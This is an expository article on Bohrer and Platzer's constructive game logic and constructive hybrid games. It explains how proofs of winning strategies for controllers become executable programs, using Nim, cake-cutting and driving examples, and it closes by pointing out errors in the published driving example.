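# Rose Bohrer and André Platzer's constructive game logic and constructive hybrid games

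## Proving control software safe against an opponent, before 2020

Constructive game logic (CGL) and constructive differential game logic (CdGL) are logics for games between a computer-controlled player and an opponent. A proof in either logic that the player can win contains a program that plays the winning strategy. Rose Bohrer and André Platzer, her doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon University, developed both logics and published them in 2020 (the papers first listed her as Brandon Bohrer). Bohrer completed her doctorate in 2021 and became an assistant professor at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Platzer now works at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany.

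Control software, such as a program that brakes a car or steers an aircraft, has to act correctly whatever its surroundings do, but testing can only sample what they might do. The logics address this problem through formal verification, in which engineers describe the machine and its surroundings in a mathematical model, then prove a theorem about every behaviour the model allows. A cautious modeller treats the surroundings as an opponent, even if they are not hostile. Platzer (2014) observes in *Differential Game Logic* that two robots are already in a game if neither knows the other's aims, because a worst-case analysis has to assume that they might interfere with each other.

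Every game discussed here has two players who both see the full state of play, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Our player, usually the controller, is called Angel, and the opponent, usually the environment, is called Demon. At any moment, the active player makes the choices while the dormant player observes.

### The language of games

A game is a program in which some choices belong to Angel and some to Demon. The simplest construct is the assignment, which involves no choice by either player. For example, `t := 0` resets a clock, as a car's controller might do at the start of each control cycle. A free choice, `own := *`, lets the active player pick any number for the speed of her car. Real cars have limits, so a test follows: `?(−3 ≤ own ≤ 3)`. If the condition holds, play continues with nothing changed. If it fails, the active player has broken the rules and loses immediately.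 The semicolon in `own := *; ?(−3 ≤ own ≤ 3)` joins two games in sequence, so the second starts from the state in which the first ended.

The sign `∪` gives the active player a choice between two branches. In `lead := 1 ∪ lead := −1`, she decides whether the car in front goes faster or slower than the surrounding traffic. That decision should belong to the other driver, and the role swap, or dual, written as a raised d, transfers it. Inside the braces of `{lead := 1 ∪ lead := −1}ᵈ`, the active player becomes dormant and the opponent chooses. Platzer compares this to turning a chessboard around so that the players change sides. The swap also transfers the penalties, so the opponent loses the game if a test inside a dual fails.

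Repetition, `α*`, plays the game α zero or more times, like the control loop of a car. Before each round, the active player decides whether to play it or stop, and she must eventually stop. She does not have to announce the number of rounds in advance, which matters because the right number often depends on what the other driver does.

These constructs are enough for games played in discrete steps. Hybrid games add differential equations, which let time pass. In `x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0`, a car's position x changes at the rate v and its speed v changes at the rate a. The active player chooses how long the motion lasts, which may be zero, but the condition after the `&` must hold throughout. Here the condition v ≥ 0 keeps a braking car from rolling backwards.

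The conference slides for Bohrer and Platzer's *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) combine all eight constructs in a game about tailgating. With the variables spelled out, one round of it reads:

```
choose speed:   own := *; ?(−3 ≤ own ≤ 3);
other driver:   {lead := 1 ∪ lead := −1}ᵈ;
physics:        {t := 0; {t′ = 1, gap′ = lead − own & t ≤ 2}; ?(t ≥ 1)}ᵈ
```

Angel picks her speed, Demon picks the speed of the car ahead, and then Demon lets the physics run for between one and two units of time. Without the lower limit, Demon could keep shortening the intervals so that the total time never passed a certain point and Angel never arrived.

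### Diamond and box formulas

A game in this language fixes the rules and leaves the goal open. The goal comes from a formula around the game. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel can play α so that the postcondition φ holds at the end, whatever Demon does, if she starts as the active player. The box formula [α]φ means the same for an Angel who starts dormant. So ⟨lead := 1 ∪ lead := −1⟩ lead = 1 is true, since Angel simply picks the first branch, and [lead := 1 ∪ lead := −1] lead = 1 is false, since a dormant Angel cannot keep Demon from picking the second. (Platzer's earlier logic ties the name Angel to the diamond and reads the box as a claim about Demon's strategy. The difference is one of naming.)

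Two formulas about the tailgating game show what a strategy looks like. In the first, Demon decides how many rounds to play, and Angel has to keep the gap above zero. She can always choose the speed −1. The gap then changes at the rate lead + 1, which is either 0 or 2, so it never shrinks. In the second, Angel decides when to stop, and she wants to close the gap to some small distance ε or less. She chooses the speed 3, which shrinks the gap by at least 2 in every round, so she can eventually stop. Neither strategy works for the other goal, because the first may never close the gap and the second may run into the car ahead. A formula that requires one strategy to achieve both goals is a reach-avoid property.

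### From Parikh's game logic to hybrid games

Before the diamond and the box were used for games, Vaughan Pratt's dynamic logic of 1976 applied them to ordinary programs, which have only one kind of chooser. In that logic, [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after some run. Rohit Parikh's game logic of 1983 added a second player by introducing the role swap. Parikh's logic was propositional and dealt with discrete games on finitely many states, so it could not express a numerical gap or motion.

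Platzer took dynamic logic in another direction in 2008 by adding differential equations. The result, differential dynamic logic, describes hybrid systems, which mix computation with continuous motion but still have only one kind of chooser. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among the designs verified with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic.

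The tailgating problem is awkward to express with only one kind of chooser. If the engineer puts a box in front of the whole model, the formula means that every speed Angel might pick is safe, which is false. With a diamond, it means only that a good outcome is possible, perhaps because the driver ahead cooperates. Engineers usually write the controller's strategy into the model by hand, as a test that only safe speeds pass, and then prove the box formula. A few alternating boxes and diamonds can express a few alternating moves, but a loop in which the two sides respond to each other for an unknown number of rounds needs the role swap.

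Platzer's differential game logic (dGL), published in a journal in 2015, has both differential equations and the operator that swaps the two players. He proved that it is strictly more expressive than the logic of hybrid systems. His running example has two robots, WALL·E and EVE, on a one-dimensional planet. They start at most one unit apart with equal velocities. In each round WALL·E, as Demon, accelerates or brakes at rate 1; then EVE, as Angel, also accelerates or brakes at rate 1; then WALL·E lets up to one unit of time pass. EVE must be within one unit of him whenever he ends the game. She wins by copying his move, which keeps their velocities equal and the distance constant. If EVE had to choose first, WALL·E could do the opposite in the first round, copy her in the second, and be out of range by the end of the second round.

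In a game logic, the model contains only the rules, and this copying strategy belongs to the proof. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Constructive Game Logic*, consider this separation a main advantage of such logics, because people have to trust the specification. If the specification is wrong, even a correct proof doesn't show that the system is safe, and a short list of rules is easier to check than one that also includes a controller.

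### Why a winning strategy on paper is not enough

A dGL proof establishes that a winning strategy exists but may not provide one, because of how the logic defines winning. For a game α and a set X of states that satisfy Angel's goal, Platzer defines the winning region ς_α(X) as the set of states from which she can force the play into X. For a choice between α and β, the region is the union ς_α(X) ∪ ς_β(X). For α followed by β, it is ς_α(ς_β(X)), since Angel must play α so as to end up where she can win β. Angel's strategy can be read from these two clauses, but the clause for the role swap αᵈ defines her winning region only through what her opponent cannot do. She wins αᵈ from exactly those states where the active player of α could not force the play out of X.

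The step is legitimate in classical logic because hybrid games are determined, meaning that from every state exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy. A proof that Demon has no winning strategy therefore proves that Angel has one, without finding any of her moves. The winning regions cannot in general be computed by working backwards from the goal, since for some games the calculation is still incomplete after any finite number of steps. Platzer notes that once the winning states are known, searching the available moves would be enough to find a strategy, but that this search can be hard where the moves form a continuum, as speeds do.

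For some games no amount of searching will help. Let Demon name a computer program p, and let Angel answer whether p eventually halts (h = 1) or runs forever (h = 0):

```
{p := *}ᵈ; {h := 1 ∪ h := 0}; ?(h = 1 ↔ p halts)
```

Classical logic proves in two lines that Angel can win. Either p halts and she passes the test by answering 1, or it does not and she passes by answering 0. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can give the right answer for every p, so no computer can play this strategy. *The Fertile Steppe* (2025), a work on computability logic, another logic that interprets formulas as games, uses the same two alternatives to illustrate that knowing one of them is true does not provide a way to tell which.

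The final test in the halting game is as hard as the question itself, so arguably nobody could referee it. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes a game whose result anyone can check by running a program once. The program, g, lists the members of a certain set S of whole numbers. Demon picks a positive number x₁, Angel replies with x₂, Demon picks x₃, and Demon wins if x₁ + x₂ = g(x₃). Infinitely many numbers lie outside S, so Angel can always win by choosing x₂ to make the sum one of them. But S is chosen so that no program can list infinitely many numbers outside it, which means no program can play Angel's strategy. If a program could, starting it on 1 would give a sum outside S, using that sum as the next opening would give a larger one, and so on without end.

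The fault is in the step "either p halts or it does not", an instance of the law of the excluded middle. Bohrer and Platzer trace the difference between classical and constructive logic to this law. A classical proof may branch on a condition that no computer can decide, and the strategy it describes then branches on that condition too. Control software can have the same problem, because no program can decide whether two real numbers are exactly equal.

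A constructive proof of "A or B" must include a way to compute which of the two holds. A constructive proof that a number with some property exists must include a way to compute such a number, and a constructive proof that A implies B must be a method for turning evidence for A into evidence for B. These methods are programs, and the Curry–Howard correspondence makes the match between proofs and programs exact. A proposition corresponds to a type, which specifies what a program takes in and returns. A proof of the proposition corresponds to a program of that type, and simplifying the proof corresponds to running the program.

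Logicians had worked out the correspondence between constructive proofs and programs for mathematics and for functional programs, but hardly at all for logics with programs inside their formulas. With games, it is easy to see what the correspondence should be. In Bohrer and Platzer's logic, "A or B" is itself a game, ⟨?A ∪ ?B⟩ with a trivial goal, in which Angel picks a side and must then pass its test. The excluded middle is the case where B is "not A". Angel always wins this game classically, but to win it constructively she needs a program that picks the right side, and the halting game shows that no such program exists for some A. Evidence that Angel wins a larger game is also a program that makes her choices, which Bohrer and Platzer call a realizer in their 2020 papers.

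### What could already be turned into code

By 2018, methods for carrying safety proofs over to running software were well advanced for hybrid systems. Stefan Mitsch and Platzer had built ModelPlex, which generates a runtime monitor from a verified model. The monitor checks whether the machine's behavior fits the model as it operates, and triggers a failsafe action such as braking when it doesn't. The controller can then be anything, even a learned one that nobody could verify, because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback. Platzer's overview describes reinforcement learning inside such a safety sandbox. The safety argument holds only while the machine's surroundings also behave as the model assumes.

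ModelPlex monitors were formulas about real numbers, which a processor cannot evaluate exactly. Bohrer, Yong Kiam Tan, Mitsch, Magnus Myreen and Platzer solved this problem in 2018 with VeriPhy, a chain of tools that leads from the proof to machine code. Bohrer's project page at WPI, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, describes the steps. KeYmaera X produces the safety proof for the model, and a separate, verified program rechecks it. The tools replace the monitor's real-number calculations with interval arithmetic, which uses a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL verifies that translation. The tools then generate and compile a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct. The finished controller replaces an unsafe command from the untrusted part with the proven fallback. The team tried the code on a ground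 robot with a Raspberry Pi computer and in the simulator AirSim.

Neither tool accepted games. Fully automatic methods could find strategies only for restricted classes of hybrid games, such as rectangular games. The problem is undecidable for hybrid games in general, and Bohrer and Platzer concluded that a person should help find the proof and a machine should then extract the strategy. A dGL proof was unsuitable for this because it might not contain a strategy to extract. Even an extracted strategy would have to be converted into a hybrid system before a tool like VeriPhy could accept it. Bohrer and Platzer call this conversion reification in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020).

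## Constructive game logic for games in discrete steps (early 2020)

Bohrer and Platzer presented constructive game logic at the European Symposium on Programming (ESOP) in 2020. It covers games in which the players change numbers in discrete steps, with no motion in between. Angel has to follow a strategy that a computer can carry out. Demon has no such limit, because he represents whatever the controller may meet, which need not be a computer. Angel's strategy must win even if Demon chooses his moves by solving the halting problem.

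Only Angel has a realizer. It can read the current state of the game, including the result of each move Demon makes, but not his strategy. Similarly, a real controller can measure the speed of the car ahead but not the driver's intentions.

The variables hold rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). A program can always determine whether two fractions are equal and, if not, which is larger, so Angel's strategy may branch on any such comparison. A program cannot always do this for real numbers, which Bohrer and Platzer left for their paper on hybrid games.

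### Nim, a cake and a counter

In the subtraction game, a version of Nim, two players take turns to remove 1, 2 or 3 from a counter c, and whoever empties it loses. One round, called Nim below, reads:

```
active player:   {c := c − 1 ∪ c := c − 2 ∪ c := c − 3}; ?(c > 0);
dormant player:  {{c := c − 1 ∪ c := c − 2 ∪ c := c − 3}; ?(c > 0)}ᵈ
```

Suppose the counter starts at 9 and Demon moves first, so Angel starts dormant. Whenever Demon removes k, Angel removes 4 − k, so each full round lowers the counter by 4. Demon therefore faces 9, then 5, then 1. Any move from 1 fails the test c > 0, so he loses.

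The same strategy works whenever c leaves the remainder 1 on division by 4, which gives the formula

```
c > 0 → c mod 4 = 1 → [Nim*] c mod 4 = 1
```

The postcondition may look like a strange way to express a win. Demon controls the loop here, so he can stop after any round, and the formula guarantees that the remainder is 1 whenever he does. If he plays on instead, he eventually faces the number 1 and has no legal move. A property that holds before and after every round, like c mod 4 = 1, is an invariant. Angel's program does not even need to remember what Demon removed, because the new remainder gives it away:

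```
after each of Demon's moves:
    if c mod 4 = 2:        c := c − 1
    else if c mod 4 = 3:   c := c − 2
    else:                  c := c − 3
```

Cake-cutting involves the choice of a number. The active player cuts the cake by picking a fraction x, and the dormant player decides who gets which piece. With a for the active player's share and d for the dormant player's, the game is

```
active player cuts:      x := *; ?(0 ≤ x ≤ 1);
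dormant player chooses:  {{a := x; d := 1 − x} ∪ {a := 1 − x; d := x}}ᵈ
```

Angel can secure half the cake in either role. If she cuts, she picks x = 0.5, and Demon's decision makes no difference. If Demon cuts, she takes the piece of size x when x ≥ 0.5 and the other piece otherwise. The second strategy requires comparing x with 0.5 exactly, so with real numbers she could only guarantee a share as close to half as she likes.

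A third game shows why Angel must not have to announce the number of rounds in advance. A counter starts at 10, Demon lowers it by 1 or 2 in each round, and Angel decides when to stop:

```
c := 10; {{c := c − 1 ∪ c := c − 2}ᵈ}*; ?(0 ≤ c ≤ 2)
```

She wins by stopping as soon as the counter is 2 or less, since subtracting 1 or 2 from 3 or more cannot give a negative number. If she had to fix the number of rounds first, Demon could beat her, because she needs at least 8 rounds if Demon always subtracts 1 but at most 5 if Demon always subtracts 2.

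### How a realizer plays

A realizer plays one move at a time. It returns Angel's next decision together with another realizer, which plays the rest of the game. What it has to contain depends on the game and on Angel's role:

| Game | Angel is active | Angel is dormant |
|---|---|---|
| choice, α ∪ β | a function that reads the state and returns 0 (play α) or 1 (play β), with a realizer for that branch | a pair of realizers, one for each branch Demon may pick |
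| free assignment, x := * | a function that reads the state and returns a number, with a realizer for the rest | a function that takes Demon's number and returns a realizer for the rest |
| test, ?φ | evidence for φ, with a realizer for the rest | a function that takes Demon's evidence for φ and returns a realizer for the rest |
| loop, α* | a recursive program that is bound to stop | a stream that can supply a realizer for one more round whenever Demon wants it |

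Ordinary assignments require nothing from Angel, and a comparison such as x ≥ 0 has an empty realizer because a program can check it. For a sequence α; β, the realizer for α is followed by one for β. A role swap moves play from one column of the table to the other.

For example, suppose Demon picks any number x, and Angel then either keeps it or flips its sign. Angel's goal is x ≥ 0. Her realizer is a function that takes x and returns 1 (flip) if x < 0 and 0 (keep) otherwise, followed by the empty realizer for the goal.

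Demon may find his moves by any means, but to pass a test he must give evidence that a computer can use, and Angel may use it too. If the test requires that a number with some property exist, his evidence includes such a number, and Angel's later moves can depend on it. If no evidence exists, Demon has broken the rules and Angel wins at once.

When Angel controls a loop, she must eventually stop it. To make x larger than y by repeating x := x + 1, her realizer checks whether x > y, stops if so, and otherwise plays a round and calls itself. Each call must decrease some measure that cannot decrease forever, such as a whole number that counts down to 0. When Demon controls the loop, Angel must be ready for any number of rounds, so her realizer carries evidence for an invariant and updates it each round. Suppose that Demon first shows that x > 0 and then repeats x := x + 1 as often as he likes,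 while Angel must be able to name a positive number no larger than x. She notes the original value of x, names it every time, and reuses Demon's evidence that it is positive.

A realizer wins if every play against it ends either in the goal or with Demon breaking a rule. A formula is valid if a single realizer wins from every state. This definition runs the game forwards with Angel's program already fixed, whereas the winning regions of dGL are calculated backwards from the goal. It also makes loops easier to describe, because for a fixed realizer the possible results of a loop are just those reached after a finite number of rounds, possibly zero. Bohrer and Platzer prove this in the extended version of their paper. The same is not true of the backward calculation.

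### Building a strategy with proof rules

Writing realizers by hand would be tedious for a large game, so CGL has proof rules, most of which build a strategy in the way the table suggests. To prove ⟨α ∪ β⟩φ, one proves either ⟨α⟩φ or ⟨β⟩φ, and the proof records which. To prove [α ∪ β]φ, one proves both [α]φ and [β]φ. To prove ⟨x := *⟩φ, one names a computable value for x and shows that φ holds for it. To prove [?φ]ψ, one assumes φ and proves ψ. When the right move depends on the state, a rule called split lets one distinguish the cases f ≤ g and f > g for any two computable quantities f and g. Angel's strategy for choosing a piece of cake applies split to x and 0.5.

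The rules for loops require more ingenuity from the person doing the proof:

```
Demon controls the loop. To prove [α*]φ, find an invariant J and show:
    J holds at the start
    if J holds, then [α]J
    if J holds, then φ

Angel controls the loop. To prove ⟨α*⟩φ, find a condition C and a measure m and show:
    C holds at the start
    if C holds and m = m₀ > 0, then ⟨α⟩(C and m < m₀)
    if C holds and m = 0, then φ
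```

In the Nim game that starts at 9, J is "c > 0 and c mod 4 = 1", and the second step contains the three-way case distinction in Angel's program.

The rule with a measure covers the Nim positions in which Angel moves first and the remainder is 0, 2 or 3. She always leaves Demon a number with remainder 1, and she can stop the loop once c is 2, 3 or 4, since her next move then leaves him with 1. The proof in the extended version uses c/4, rounded down, as the measure. This doesn't quite work, because if Angel moves from 7 to 5 and Demon from 5 to 4, the measure stays at 1. The measure (c − 1)/4, rounded down, repairs the proof, since it falls by one in every round and reaches 0 exactly at 2, 3 and 4.

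Another rule, monotonicity, allows Angel to replace her goal with any weaker one. It also allows a proof to use an intermediate claim between two moves. In Nim, each player has three possible moves, so a round has nine combinations, but a claim about the remainder after the first player's move reduces the work to three cases for each player. If every run of an ordinary program ends with φ and every run ends with ψ, then every run ends with both. Monotonicity matters more for games because this principle fails for them. For example, an Angel who can choose between x := 1 and x := −1 can achieve either x = 1 or x = −1, but not both together.

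### From a proof to a strategy, on paper

Bohrer and Platzer proved that these rules are sound, meaning that every formula with a proof is valid. Because a valid formula here has a realizer by definition, soundness also provides a winning program, whereas in most logics it only guarantees that provable formulas are true. The results about constructivity therefore have short proofs. Bohrer and Platzer say that this is by design, and that the hard part was finding the right definition of a realizer.

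The Existential Property is the simplest of these results. If "there is an x such that φ" has a proof, then some computable function of the state produces such an x. By the Disjunction Property, if "φ or ψ" has a proof, then some computable function of the state picks a side that holds. It may pick different sides in different states. For example, "x > 0 or x < 1" has a proof, but the function must pick x > 0 when x = 5 and x < 1 when x = −5, because the other side is false there.

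Both properties are about games with a single move, because in CGL "there is an x such that φ" is shorthand for ⟨x := *⟩φ, and "φ or ψ" is a choice between two tests. The Strategy Property extends them to every game. Given a proof of ⟨α⟩φ or [α]φ from some assumptions, there is a realizer that wins α with goal φ from every state where the assumptions hold.

Bohrer and Platzer call their argument for this theorem an algorithm on paper, and an implementation came later. The argument combines the realizers for the parts of a game into a realizer for the whole, so following it through a particular proof produces the strategy as a program.

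The algorithm has a gap where a proof relies on arithmetic. Julia Robinson showed in 1949 that no program can decide which statements about rational numbers are true. Bohrer and Platzer postponed a full set of arithmetical rules and included one that accepts any arithmetical statement with a realizer but gives no method for finding that realizer. The Nim and cake-cutting strategies only need comparisons and remainders, so the gap doesn't affect them. If a proof relied on a deep existence theorem about fractions, the program for that step would have to be supplied separately.

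### Proofs that simplify themselves

A CGL proof is also a program in a second sense, because its written form, the proof term, is an expression in a small functional programming language. Running the program means simplifying the proof. Suppose someone proves [α ∪ β]φ by proving both [α]φ and [β]φ, and then uses only [α]φ. The proof of [β]φ was a detour, and one simplification step removes it. A proof with no detours left is in normal form.

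Bohrer and Platzer proved two properties of this simplification process for proofs without open assumptions. Progress means that every such proof is either in normal form or can be simplified another step, and preservation means that the simplified proof still proves the same formula. These two properties alone do not guarantee that simplification ends. They had to be careful with loops that Demon controls, which would unfold forever if each round immediately unfolded the next.

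Simplifying a proof, unlike playing the game, involves no game state, so if the strategy tests whether x ≥ 0.5, that test remains in the normal form. Simplification mainly helps software that processes proofs, because a program that only has to handle normal forms is easier to write.

### Games that nobody wins by computation

The formula ⟨α⟩¬φ ∨ [α]φ expresses the determinacy of classical games: either the active player can prevent φ or the dormant player can achieve it. It is not valid in CGL, because when α is a game that does nothing, the formula becomes "not φ or φ", which is the excluded middle.

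In the number game from *Undecidable problems*, for example, the player who picks x₂ has a winning strategy, but no program can play it. The player who picks x₁ and x₃ has no winning strategy. Angel therefore has no computable winning strategy in either role.

A proof that Angel cannot lose therefore no longer counts as a proof that she can win. CGL defines the role swap directly, so that she wins αᵈ as the active player exactly when she wins α as the dormant one. The engineer also has more to prove. In Nim, Bohrer and Platzer needed one strategy for the remainder 1 and another for the remainders 0, 2 and 3. Together the strategies cover every position in that game, but each needed its own proof.

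Other restrictions come from game logic itself and have nothing to do with constructivity. The games contain no chance moves and no hidden information, as an attempt to model a coin toss shows:

```
{coin := 0 ∪ coin := 1}ᵈ; {guess := 0 ∪ guess := 1}; ?(guess = coin)
```

Demon chooses how the coin lands, with no probabilities involved, and Angel sees the result before she guesses, so she copies it and wins every time. A proved strategy may likewise read any variable in the model, even one for which the real machine has no sensor. Bohrer and Platzer suggest limiting which variables a strategy can read, but leave this to future work.

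*Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) instead allows three players, each with their own goal, who may form coalitions. This suits vehicles that have different destinations but share the goal of avoiding a crash, where a worst-case analysis would be too pessimistic. The players still have perfect information, and the logic is classical and keeps determinacy for two-player games.

### Earlier and later constructive program logics

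Bohrer and Platzer claim the first constructive game logic and the first reading of proofs as programs for an expressive program logic. The second claim is the stronger one. Degen and others had looked for an Existential Property in propositional dynamic logic, which has no numerical variables, but doubted that one of their own central rules was practical. Degen also described the version with numerical variables as an open problem. In 2010 Kamide turned proofs into programs for a small part of the same logic that lacks tests and unbounded loops. Others had embedded program logics in constructive proof assistants such as Coq, but their constructivity comes from the proof assistant.

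Whether CGL was the first constructive game logic depends on what counts as one. In 2005 Wijesekera and Nerode published a constructive version of concurrent dynamic logic, which Bohrer and Platzer describe as a fragment of game logic. The 2005 logic therefore covered some games, but its semantics defined truth in terms of growing states of knowledge, and it did not produce programs that play them.

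Later research on related logics has mostly taken a different approach. In *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic*, Zenger (2026) calls the study of constructive logics of change "arguably still in its infancy". The thesis covers logics of time and knowledge, and its overview of earlier work does not mention CGL. Zenger also warns that the reasoning about these logics is classical, so the theorems do not come with programs as CGL's do.

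Dalmonte and de Groot's *Intuitionistic Monotone Modal Logic* (2026) is closer in subject. They study a constructive logic built on monotonicity, the principle that remains valid for games, and note that the classical version of this family includes game logic. They prove that their logic is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given formula has a proof. CGL is undecidable because it contains the arithmetic of fractions. But their logic has no loops, numbers or role swaps, and they do not cite CGL. *The Constructive μ-calculus* (2026) uses games to explain what the formulas of another logic mean, whereas the formulas of CGL are about games.

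## Constructive hybrid games with continuous motion (mid-2020)

CGL cannot describe continuous motion or real-valued quantities, such as a car's movement between two decisions of its controller or its position and speed. Bohrer and Platzer extended it to CdGL in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, which they presented at the International Joint Conference on Automated Reasoning (IJCAR) in mid-2020. CdGL's variables hold real numbers. It describes motion with differential equations, as dGL does, and one player chooses how long the motion lasts. CdGL also reinterprets each formula about a game as a type, and a winning strategy is a program of that type. Most proof rules stay the same, but arithmetic changes a good deal.

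### Comparing real numbers

A program cannot store every digit of a number like √2, so it works with approximations, which it can make as precise as needed. This is enough for adding and multiplying, but not for deciding whether a number x ≥ 0 is exactly zero. Even if the first thousand digits are all 0, the next one may be nonzero. A program that keeps checking until it finds a nonzero digit will run forever if x is zero, and one that stops checking early will sometimes give the wrong answer.

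A program can always compare f and g to within a tolerance ε > 0. CdGL lets a proof split into the cases f > g and f < g + ε, and the program chooses between them by computing f − g with an error of less than ε/2. If the result is above ε/2, then f > g; otherwise, f < g + ε. When f exceeds g by less than ε, both cases hold and the program may return either.

The minimum and maximum of two real numbers are computable exactly. To compute min(f, g) to within a thousandth, a program only needs f and g to within a thousandth, and it doesn't have to determine which is smaller. Bohrer and Platzer describe a program that copies the bits of f and g while they agree and commits to one number at the first difference. If the bits never differ, the copied number is still correct. In the cake-cutting game, max(x, 1 − x) is therefore the exact size of the larger piece, even though no program can always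 determine which piece is larger.

Variables in these games hold real numbers as Errett Bishop's constructive analysis defines them. A variable may hold any real number, including one that no program can compute, but every function in the logic must be computable. Computable functions are continuous, so Angel cannot calculate her acceleration with a formula that jumps from full throttle to full braking at an exact position.

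### From formulas to types

For each state of the game, CdGL translates a formula into a type in a system similar to that of the proof assistant Coq. The formula holds in that state if the type has a program. The translation treats the two roles as mirror images:

| Formula | Type | What Angel's strategy is |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨α ∪ β⟩φ | ⟨α⟩φ + ⟨β⟩φ | a strategy for one branch, labelled left or right |
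| [α ∪ β]φ | [α]φ × [β]φ | a pair of strategies, one for each branch |
| ⟨x := *⟩φ | Σ v : ℝ. φ(v) | a number v with evidence for φ(v) |
| [x := *]φ | Π v : ℝ. φ(v) | a function that turns any number v into evidence for φ(v) |
| ⟨x′ = f & ψ⟩φ | Σ d ≥ 0. (ψ up to time d) × (φ at time d) | a duration d, with evidence that ψ holds throughout and φ at the end |
| [x′ = f & ψ]φ | Π d ≥ 0. (ψ up to time d) ⇒ (φ at time d) | a function that takes Demon's duration and his evidence for ψ, and returns evidence for φ |

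As in CGL, Angel has to compute her own choices but accepts Demon's as inputs, however he found them. (In the paper, the name Angel passes to whichever player is choosing. Here she is still our player.)

For a differential equation, the active player also supplies the motion as a function of time that solves the equation. This adds no extra choice, because CdGL only admits equations with a single solution from each starting state. It requires that, near every permitted state, one can compute a bound on how sharply the right-hand side f varies. A constructive version of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem then gives the solution by repeated approximation, even if no closed formula exists. Others had already checked this theorem in Coq.

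### The driving game

Bohrer and Platzer demonstrate the logic with a car on a straight road. The car has position x, speed v and acceleration a. It can speed up at a rate of at most A and brake at a rate of at most B. Angel chooses the acceleration, and Demon chooses how long the car moves before she may choose again, up to a limit T:

```
ctrl:    t := 0; a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)
plant:   {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}ᵈ
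```

The car starts at rest at x = 0, and the goal is at position g. If "start" stands for these conditions together with A, B, T > 0, the three properties are:

```
safety:       start → ⟨{ctrl; plant}^×⟩ x ≤ g
liveness:     start → ⟨{ctrl; plant; {?t ≥ T/2}ᵈ}*⟩ x ≥ g
reach-avoid:  start → ⟨{ctrl; plant; ?x ≤ g; {?t ≥ T/2}ᵈ}*⟩ (x = g ∧ v = 0)
```

The sign × marks a loop that Demon controls, written in full as {{αᵈ}*}ᵈ. Safety means that whenever Demon ends the game, the car has not passed the goal, and liveness means that Angel can eventually get the car to the goal.

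Each of the first two properties has a useless solution, since a car that never moves is safe. A car that always accelerates at rate A is live, but with A = 2 it passes a goal 100 metres away at 20 metres per second. In the reach-avoid formula, Angel must pass the test x ≤ g in every round, and she wins only when the car stands still at the goal.

Demon's test t ≥ T/2 prevents him from stalling the game with ever shorter cycles, as the lower limit does in the tailgating game. Without it, he could choose cycles of 1 second, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which would add up to less than 2 seconds, and a car with A = 2 would never get past 4 metres. Safety doesn't need the test, because a car that has run out of time is safe. In the reach-avoid formula, Demon's test comes after Angel's, so Demon can end a cycle at any moment. If the car is past the goal at that moment, Angel loses before Demon has to justify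 the short cycle.

As an illustration of the safety half, with numbers that are not from the paper, let A = 2, B = 4, T = 1 and g = 100. Before choosing an acceleration a, Angel checks whether

```
x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) ≤ g
```

The first three terms give the car's position after the longest possible cycle, and the last gives the distance it would then need to brake to a stop. At x = 60 and v = 12, full acceleration gives 60 + 12 + 1 + 24.5 = 97.5, so Angel may choose it. At x = 64 and the same speed, the sum is 101.5, so she may not. She may still keep the speed constant there, which gives 64 + 12 + 0 + 18 = 94, or accelerate at up to about 1.62.

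Angel cannot always decide this inequality over the real numbers, but a comparison with tolerance ε is enough. It shows either that the left side is below g, in which case she accelerates, or that it is above g − ε, in which case she brakes. Both decisions are safe when the left side is between g − ε and g.

### Arriving exactly at the goal

It is harder to reach the goal exactly. In the extended version of the paper, Bohrer and Platzer use the same rate C = min(A, B) for speeding up and braking, and keep the speed between two curves that depend on the position. The upper curve is

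```
min(√(2Cx), √(2C(g − x)))
```

The first term is the speed of a car that has accelerated at the rate C from the start, and the second is the highest speed from which it can still stop by g. In the example above, C is 2 and the two terms are equal at the halfway point, x = 50, where each is about 14.1 metres per second.

The lower curve has the same form but uses a gentler rate c in place of C. To find c, Bohrer and Platzer start from the point where a car accelerating at the rate C needs exactly one more cycle to reach halfway, which is x = ½(√g − T√C)². Angel may have to ease off from there. A car braking at the rate c from the highest speed allowed at that point would stop at g. In the example, the point is at 36.9 metres and c is about 1.17. The lower curve guarantees that the car covers at least cT²/8 in each cycle, here about 15 centimetres, so its progress per cycle cannot shrink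 towards zero. This guarantee requires g > CT², because c is zero when the two are equal.

In each cycle, Angel calculates the acceleration that would put the car on the braking curve after time T, and uses the smaller of that value and C. She never has to decide whether she has passed the point where she must ease off, because taking the minimum automatically switches from C to the calculated value.

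Angel has to decide when to end the game, which seems to require an exact test of x = g. Bohrer and Platzer instead compare the remaining distance with a small threshold, allowing some tolerance. If the distance is clearly positive, another cycle reduces it by the guaranteed amount. If it is close to zero, Angel plays one more round, which may be unnecessary, and stops. Bohrer and Platzer had not expected an exact result, and take it as a sign that constructive proofs are not overly burdensome in practice. Where a proof needs a decidable comparison, they offer the weaker goal g − ε ≤ x ≤ g, which is realistic for a physical machine.

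The published example has some errors. Angel can win the reach-avoid game without moving, although Bohrer and Platzer say the formula rules out trivial solutions. If Angel brakes while the car is at rest, the speed would drop below zero at once, so Demon can only choose the duration 0, and he then fails his own test t ≥ T/2. The starting conditions also allow a goal behind the car, which it could never reach.

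The strategy itself fails near the goal. Suppose C = 2, T = 1 and g = 100, and the car is at x = 99.9375 with v = 0.5, which is on the upper curve. Braking at 2 would stop it at exactly 100, but the published formula gives a = −1. The car then stops after half a second at 100.0625, and Angel loses. The formula is based only on the state after a full cycle. By then, a car with this acceleration would have rolled back to 99.9375, but the model doesn't allow rolling backwards.

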